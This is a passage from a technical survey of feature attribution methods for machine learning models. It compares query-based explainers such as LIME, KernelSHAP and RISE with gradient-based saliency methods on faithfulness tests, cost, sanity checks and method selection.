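Deleting features also makes the input unrealistic, so a falling score may show only that the model handles damaged images badly. The remove-and-retrain test addresses this by deleting the highest-ranked features from every training example, training a new model, and comparing its accuracy with that of a model retrained after random deletions. This takes a lot of computation, and someone who can only query the model cannot do it. It also tests a different model. If two features carry the same information and the original model used only one,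 the retrained model can use the other and lose no accuracy, even though the explanation was right.

How well LIME's surrogate fits the model's predictions is also a limited check. Patel grouped ages in different ways and found that the median R², the share of variation the surrogate explains, stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 even when the attribution to age clearly changed. Sarpong and Commey report earlier findings that a method ranked best by one faithfulness measure often ranks worst by another.

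### Tests with a known answer

A stronger test uses a model whose correct explanation is known in advance. Zhou and colleagues tested S-LIME on the function

$$f(x)=10\sin(\pi x_1x_2)+20(x_3-0.05)^2+5.2x_4+5x_5$$

at the point (0.51, 0.49, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). They expected the order x₃, x₁, x₂, x₄, x₅. But the slopes at that point are 18.0 for x₃, 11.3 for x₂, 10.9 for x₁, 5.2 for x₄ and 5.0 for x₅, so x₂ should come before x₁. S-LIME chose the same order in all 20 runs. The paper reports only this agreement, which would be equally perfect if the order were wrong every time.

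Testing an explainer on a known model can also reveal errors that reruns would miss. *Regional Explanations* (2026) applied LIME to a piecewise-linear model that ignores one feature in part of the input space. LIME still gave that feature a non-zero coefficient there, probably because its samples extended into the region where the feature matters. More queries would make this coefficient more precise but would not correct it. LIME's coefficients did match the values that Garreau and Mardaoui derived for their shape detectors. Before explaining a black box, a user can run a similar check by applying the explainer to a linear model with the same number of features and the same query budget. Any error beyond what the method's definition implies must come from sampling or from the settings.

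Simple models may not behave like large networks, so other tests train a realistic network to respond to a known feature. Zhao and colleagues used classifiers trained to misclassify traffic signs that carry a small added pattern. A correct explanation of the misclassification should highlight that pattern. They scored each method by the overlap between the highlighted region and the pattern, divided by the total area the two cover.

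| Method | Pattern planted by BadNet | Pattern planted by TrojanAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Detection tool alone | 0.000 | 0.150 |
| LIME | 0.385 | 0.599 |
| BayLIME | 0.406 | 0.637 |

BayLIME used the detection tool's output as its prior and did slightly better than LIME. This was true even where the output missed the pattern completely, because it was still close to the pattern. Both methods highlighted as many pixels as the pattern contained, a number a user would not normally know.

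For text, Sarpong and Commey describe a test that adds a known word to the training data as a shortcut, confirms that the trained model relies on it, and checks whether the explanation ranks the word near the top. The confirmation is essential because the model may ignore the word, in which case an explanation that omits it would be correct. Passing the test shows only that a method can find strong, isolated evidence. A method that finds one decisive word may still divide credit badly among 20 weak ones.

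### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use additive attributions. The right-hand column applies it to a hypothetical KernelSHAP explanation of a loan refusal.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Model, training data and output explained | Boosted trees trained on past loans; probability of repayment |
| 2. Features, grouping and processing for display | 20 application fields; signed scores, not rescaled |
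| 3. Baseline or reference data | 100 past applicants chosen at random |
| 4. Treatment of absent features, or distribution of perturbations | Values drawn from those applicants, regardless of the known features |
| 5. Path or sampling design | 1,000 subsets, each paired with its complement |
| 6. Axioms satisfied and not satisfied | Complete in every run; other Shapley properties only approximate |
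| 7. Query budget, seeds and uncertainty | 100,000 queries per run; five seeds; 95% intervals |
| 8. Sanity checks | Attributions change after retraining on shuffled labels |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Deletion with two replacement values; rank correlation between seeds |
| 10. Known failure modes | Age and years in the job are correlated, so some queries are impossible |

The sanity check in item 8 requires changing the model's weights or retraining it, so someone who can only query the model can't do this check and should say so. For a language model behind an API, item 1 should also include the model version, the date and the sampling settings, because the provider may change the model later.

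These details also help explain why two attributions of the same prediction disagree. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both explain the same output with the same features, then comparing their baselines and their treatment of absent features. The next step is to estimate each method's sampling error by comparing its attribution with one from a run that uses many more queries. If the methods differ in any of these respects, they may be measuring different things, or one of them may need more queries.

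## Comparison with gradient-based saliency methods

Query-based and gradient-based attributions can disagree about the same prediction even without sampling noise. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Much of this disagreement arises because the methods estimate different quantities.

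### Eight methods as one procedure

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju show that eight common methods all fit a linear model g to the black box f on altered copies of the input x, and return its weights:

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g}\;\mathbb E_{\xi}\big[\ell(f,g,x,\xi)\big]$$

Here ξ is a random perturbation, and its distribution defines the neighbourhood of x that the explanation covers. The loss ℓ measures how badly g fits f there. Queries are enough for a squared-error loss, which compares g with the model's scores, but a gradient-matching loss requires the model's exact gradient. The table lists the choices behind each method, with zero as the baseline.

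| Method | Altered inputs | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Input plus Gaussian noise | Scores |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus Gaussian noise | Gradients |
| Plain gradient | Input plus vanishingly small noise | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | Whole input scaled by a random factor from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient times input | Whole input scaled by a factor just below 1 | Gradients |
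| LIME | Random masks, mostly close to the full input | Scores |
| KernelSHAP | Random masks weighted by the Shapley kernel | Scores |
| Occlusion | One part masked at a time | Drops in score |

For SmoothGrad, the loss is the average of ‖∇f(x + ξ) − w‖², where w is the list of weights. The mean of a set of vectors minimizes the average squared distance to them, so the best w is the mean gradient, which SmoothGrad computes. C-LIME uses the same neighbourhood and converges to the same map for smooth models.

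The choice of neighbourhood often affects an explanation more than whether the method can access the model's gradients. If the model is f = 2x₁ + x₂ and the input is (0.1, 5), methods that add noise return the weights, 2 and 1. Methods that scale or mask the input return each weight times its feature, 0.2 and 5, which reverses the ranking of the features. Han and colleagues found the same split when they explained 100 predictions from a neural network that estimates life expectancy. Integrated gradients agreed more closely with LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion than with the plain gradient, even though it needs the model's internals and those three methods don't.

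### The no-free-lunch theorem

Let d(f, G) be the smallest maximum error, over all inputs, that a linear model can achieve in approximating f. Suppose an explanation g* for one input fits f to within a small error ε throughout a neighbourhood of that input. By the no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues, the same input has another neighbourhood in which the maximum error of g* is at least d(f, G).

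The proof uses the input where g* fits worst. Since g* is a linear model, its error there is at least d(f, G). The second neighbourhood is the straight line from x to that input.

For example, for the saturated function f(x) = min(x, 1) with x between 0 and 2, the line with the smallest maximum error is x/2 + ¼, which is never off by more than ¼. At x = 2, the plain gradient is zero, which corresponds to a flat line at height 1. This line is exact near the input but off by 1 at x = 0. Integrated gradients with baseline 0 corresponds to the line x/2, which is exact at both ends but off by ½ at x = 1.

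Two maps can therefore disagree without either being wrong. The plain gradient shows how the score responds to a small change, while integrated gradients shows how the score rose from the baseline. But the theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because the second neighbourhood may contain only inputs that no user cares about, and some explanations are still better than others within a given neighbourhood. The theorem also rules nothing out for a linear model, since d(f, G) is then zero.

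The choice of neighbourhood also affects which methods do best in tests. When Han and colleagues replaced the lowest-ranked features with zero, the masking and scaling methods were best at identifying unimportant features. When they added Gaussian noise to those features instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient were best.

For continuous data, they recommend the methods that add noise, because these recover the weights of a linear model. They also note that masking can miss a feature entirely. For example, sin(πx) is zero at both x = 1 and the baseline x = 0, so masking x has no effect, even though the slope at x = 1 is −π. This advice suits a user who wants to know how sensitive the score is to each feature, but finding how much a feature contributed relative to a baseline requires multiplying its weight by its distance from that baseline.

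### The cost of a map

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so estimating the gradient by changing one value at a time takes 150,529 queries. Saliency maps estimated from random samples typically take thousands of queries. With access to the weights, one forward and one backward pass give all the derivatives. The backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as one or two forward passes, but it needs more memory because the network must store its intermediate results.

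For a model behind an API, waiting time and price also matter. The table is based on assumed values of half a second and a tenth of a cent per reply.

| Explanation | Queries | One at a time | 50 at a time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate differences | 150,529 | 21 hours | 25 minutes | $151 |
| RISE | 8,000 | 67 minutes | 80 seconds | $8 |
| GEEX | 5,000 | 42 minutes | 50 seconds | $5 |
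| Bayesian search for an occlusion window | 200 | 100 seconds | 100 seconds | $0.20 |
| Occlusion of 196 patches | 197 | 99 seconds | 2 seconds | $0.20 |

Sending queries in parallel saves time but not money, and only helps if the method can choose its queries in advance. The Bayesian search has to wait for each reply before it picks the next window, so it takes longer than RISE, even though RISE sends forty times as many queries. Providers of language models usually charge by the token, so masking half of a long prompt nearly halves the price of reading it.

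Two studies measured running times on image classifiers that the researchers ran themselves. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024) used ResNet50. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) averaged the times over eight networks, one convolutional and the rest transformers or hybrids.

| Method | Seconds per image, Muzellec and colleagues | Seconds per image, Nishankar and colleagues |
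|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| RISE | 6.3 | 0.67 |
| LIME | – | 1.5 |
| Occlusion | 3.7 | 11.0 |

RISE took about 800 times as long as the plain gradient in the 2024 study, but only 21 times as long in the 2026 one. The ratio depends heavily on the settings and on how many masked images the hardware processes at once. The smallest times in the last column also do not reliably show how much computation the methods need, since SmoothGrad averages several gradients and should not be faster than a single one.

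The gap is smaller for text, which has fewer features. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) timed attributions for film reviews on Llama 3.1 8B. The plain gradient took 0.63 seconds and integrated gradients took 6.45. ReAGent, which replaces tokens and runs the model again, took 17.5 seconds, less than three times as long as integrated gradients. According to Poché and colleagues, gradient-based text attributions typically require 5 to 20 gradient computations, while perturbation-based ones require 10 to 100 forward passes.

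### Fine detail and grain

An exact gradient has a separate value for every pixel, but it magnifies rapid variation in the score. For example, if the score is sin x + 0.01 sin 1000x, a smooth wave with a ripple 1% as high, the derivative is cos x + 10 cos 1000x, so the ripple contributes ten times as much to the slope as the wave does. Differentiation multiplies a component of frequency ω by ω, while Gaussian smoothing with radius σ multiplies it by exp(−σ²ω²/2). Smoothing with σ = 0.01 therefore removes the ripple and leaves the wave almost unchanged.

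*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves general versions of both effects. The gradient amplifies high frequencies, acting as a high-pass filter, while perturbation suppresses them, acting as a low-pass filter. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) uses the same reasoning to explain why plain-gradient maps of ReLU networks look grainy.

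These frequencies describe how fast the score changes as the input changes. A map also has spatial frequencies, which describe how fast its values change from one pixel to the next. The cells of RISE's 7 × 7 grid are about 32 pixels wide, so RISE suppresses high spatial frequencies and blurs a bird's eye 8 pixels wide into the surrounding head.

GEEX with independent noise keeps a separate value for every pixel, but its sampling error also varies from pixel to pixel, which adds graininess to the map. Getting a smooth map from queries requires either giving up detail or running many more queries.

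Query methods make up for this by working on more kinds of model, including decision trees and pipelines with rounding or look-up steps. They also depend less on a network's design than some white-box methods do. Nishankar and colleagues could run RISE, LIME and occlusion on all eight networks, but two methods that trace a transformer's attention worked on only one.

### Filtering the gradient with FORGrad

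Muzellec and colleagues found more high-frequency content in white-box saliency maps than in query-based ones. They traced much of it to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window of a network's feature maps. The backward pass sends the whole gradient to that value's position and zero to the others, which produces a chequerboard pattern. Average pooling spreads the gradient evenly over the window, and replacing max-pooling with it weakened the pattern. An untrained ResNet50 showed the same pattern as the trained one, so the cause is the architecture rather than what the network has learned.

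Their remedy, FORGrad, applies a Fourier transform to the gradient, deletes all spatial frequencies above a cut-off and transforms the result back. The attribution method then uses the filtered gradient. For each network and attribution method, they chose the cut-off that gave the highest faithfulness score on 1,280 ImageNet photographs. The score is the insertion area minus the deletion area. The table shows this score for ResNet50 on 1,280 other photographs.

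| Method | Unfiltered | With FORGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Gradient variance | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Occlusion | 0.20 | – |
| RISE | 0.41 | – |

With filtering, SmoothGrad scored close to RISE in less than a tenth of the time. Even without filtering, the gradient-variance map beat every query method except RISE, and integrated gradients beat occlusion, so the unfiltered results do not show that query methods are better as a group. The researchers tuned the filter's cut-off for the score that they report, which gives the filtered methods an advantage.

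Filtering did not always help. It lowered the score of integrated gradients from 0.11 to 0.07 on the convolutional network ConvNeXt, and raised the plain gradient's score only from 0.09 to 0.10 on a vision transformer, which has no max-pooling.

Most of the gain came from the insertion test. In a second run that replaced removed pixels with noise, the plain gradient and RISE had almost the same deletion scores (0.08 and 0.07, where lower is better), but their insertion scores were 0.27 and 0.41. Filtering raised the plain gradient's insertion score to 0.37 but slightly worsened its deletion score, to 0.09.

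A likely reason is that a smooth map restores connected regions, which a network recognises sooner than the same number of scattered pixels. But smoothness alone is not enough, since smooth blobs at random positions scored −0.018, below randomly scattered pixels at 0.041.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reduces the same noise by changing the path of integrated gradients. Its path from the baseline adds the image's dominant structure early and its fine detail late, so less noise from the detail accumulates.

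### Why another study found the opposite order

On ImageNet, Cai and Wunder ranked integrated gradients above every query method they tested, including RISE and GEEX.

| | Muzellec and colleagues | Cai and Wunder |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet50 | Inception-v3 |
| Score | Insertion minus deletion | Confidence lost under deletion |
| Replacement for removed pixels | Zero | Blurred copy of the photograph |
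| Effort for RISE | 6.3 seconds per image | 5,000 queries per image |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.881 |
| RISE | 0.41 | 0.766 |

The missing insertion test can't fully explain the reversal. When Muzellec and colleagues replaced pixels with noise, RISE also beat integrated gradients on deletion alone, by 0.07 to 0.11.

The replacement values clearly matter. In that same run, the overall score of integrated gradients fell from 0.24 to 0.06. Cai and Wunder used the blurred photograph both as the baseline for integrated gradients and as the replacement in their main test, which favours that method. When they used noise as the replacement, the lead of integrated gradients over RISE shrank from 0.115 to 0.046.

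The ranking also depends on the network. On the vision transformer, Muzellec and colleagues found integrated gradients slightly ahead of RISE even without filtering (0.19 versus 0.18). Both studies tested the effect of changing only the replacement values, and Muzellec and colleagues also compared networks. But neither reproduced the other's full set-up, so the results don't show how much each difference contributed to the reversal. Across the two studies, neither family of methods is consistently more faithful.

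### Rankings on newer networks

In a 2026 benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 methods on 1,000 images and found that rankings transfer poorly between networks. They ranked the methods on each network by how often the map's highest-valued pixel fell inside a box around the object. The average correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.35. Between ResNet-50 and a transformer with a simplified form of attention, it was 0.17.

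Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the box for 98% of images on ResNet-50, but for only 55% on that transformer. A random pixel would do so about 59% of the time.

Nishankar and colleagues conclude that slow perturbation methods bring little practical gain over fast white-box ones. They base this largely on the box test, which a random pixel often passes. They applied a stricter test, which measures how much of a map lies within the object's outline, only to gradient-based maps and the Grad-CAM family. Both tests are valid only if the network relies on the object itself. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a correct map will highlight the water and score badly.

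Their two tests of faithfulness were less conclusive. One correlates the attributions of random sets of pixels with the change in score when those pixels are altered. It showed no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57), perhaps because each result used only 20 small sets. On the other test, the plain gradient and RISE had the highest averages over the eight networks, about 0.14 and 0.11, but the differences between methods were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

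RISE had the best average rank for stability under small changes to the image, but stability scores don't transfer well between models either. The gradient-variance map was among the most stable methods in the ResNet50 tests of Muzellec and colleagues, but by far the least stable on one of the transformers in the 2026 benchmark.

### Maps that survive random weights

A saliency map that traces an animal's outline can look convincing even if the method would produce the same outline for an untrained network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tests for this by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, either in all layers or in one layer at a time, and comparing the maps before and after. For the linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so it changes whenever the weights do. A related test compares the trained network's maps with those of a network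 trained on shuffled labels.

According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed these tests. Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass so that each rectified linear unit passes back only positive signals, which makes the maps cleaner but means they are no longer true gradients. Han and colleagues leave the method out of their framework because its maps can be independent of the model. Yet it scored higher than integrated gradients in the FORGrad experiments, so a good faithfulness score does not guarantee that a map depends on what the network learned. Filtering did not change which methods passed.

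*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questioned the evidence against guided backpropagation. If a photograph contains a single prominent object, a map may highlight it for a random network as well as for a trained one. The researchers therefore built tasks in which each image contains several objects and only one determines the label. On these tasks, both plain and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps clearly differed from those of a random network. The researchers still accept that a useful map must depend on the model.

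The result of the check also depends on how researchers compare the maps. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three fully connected layers of VGG16 and tested SplitLRP, a method that passes the score backwards through the network using special rules. The maps from before and after randomisation had a rank correlation of about 1.00, which suggests that the maps do not depend on those layers, but their structural similarity fell to between 0.45 and 0.56.

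Query-based maps can be equally confusing. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), RISE maps from before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity close to 1, although the patch ranking and the set of top patches changed. RISE maps are likely to behave this way because each pixel's value is the average score over all masks plus a small deviation, and only the deviation shows which pixels matter. If two maps have a mean of 0.5 and unrelated deviations of about 0.01, their cosine similarity is 0.9996. Subtracting each map's mean first reduces the similarity to about zero.

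Methods that use only outputs can't produce maps that are independent of the model in the way that guided backpropagation can, but they can still add structure from the image. LIME's superpixels follow the edges in a photograph, and GEEX multiplies its estimates by the image's difference from the baseline. A user without access to the model's weights can check for this by running the same explainer on an open network before and after randomising that network's weights. If the map barely changes, most of its structure comes from the image or the method.

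### Choosing a method

Exact gradients are the natural starting point for a neural network whose weights are available, because they take little compute and have no sampling noise. The table also lists starting points for other cases, with budgets per explanation.

| Access | Input | Budget | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a neural network | Image or text | Up to 300 gradient computations | Integrated gradients for contributions, SmoothGrad for sensitivity |
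| Scores from a smooth model | Table with up to about 100 fields | 1 or 2 queries per field | Coordinate differences for sensitivity |
| Scores from any model, including trees | Table with up to about 100 fields | About 100 queries per field | OddSHAP or paired KernelSHAP for contributions |
| Scores | Image | About 200 queries | Occlusion of patches |
| Scores | Image | Thousands of queries | RISE for regions, GEEX for detail in small images |
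| Labels only | Table with up to about 20 fields | Under 100 queries | ACE for a counterfactual |
| Text only | Prompt of up to about 200 sentences | About 1,000 calls | Random masks over sentences, with a score that compares replies |
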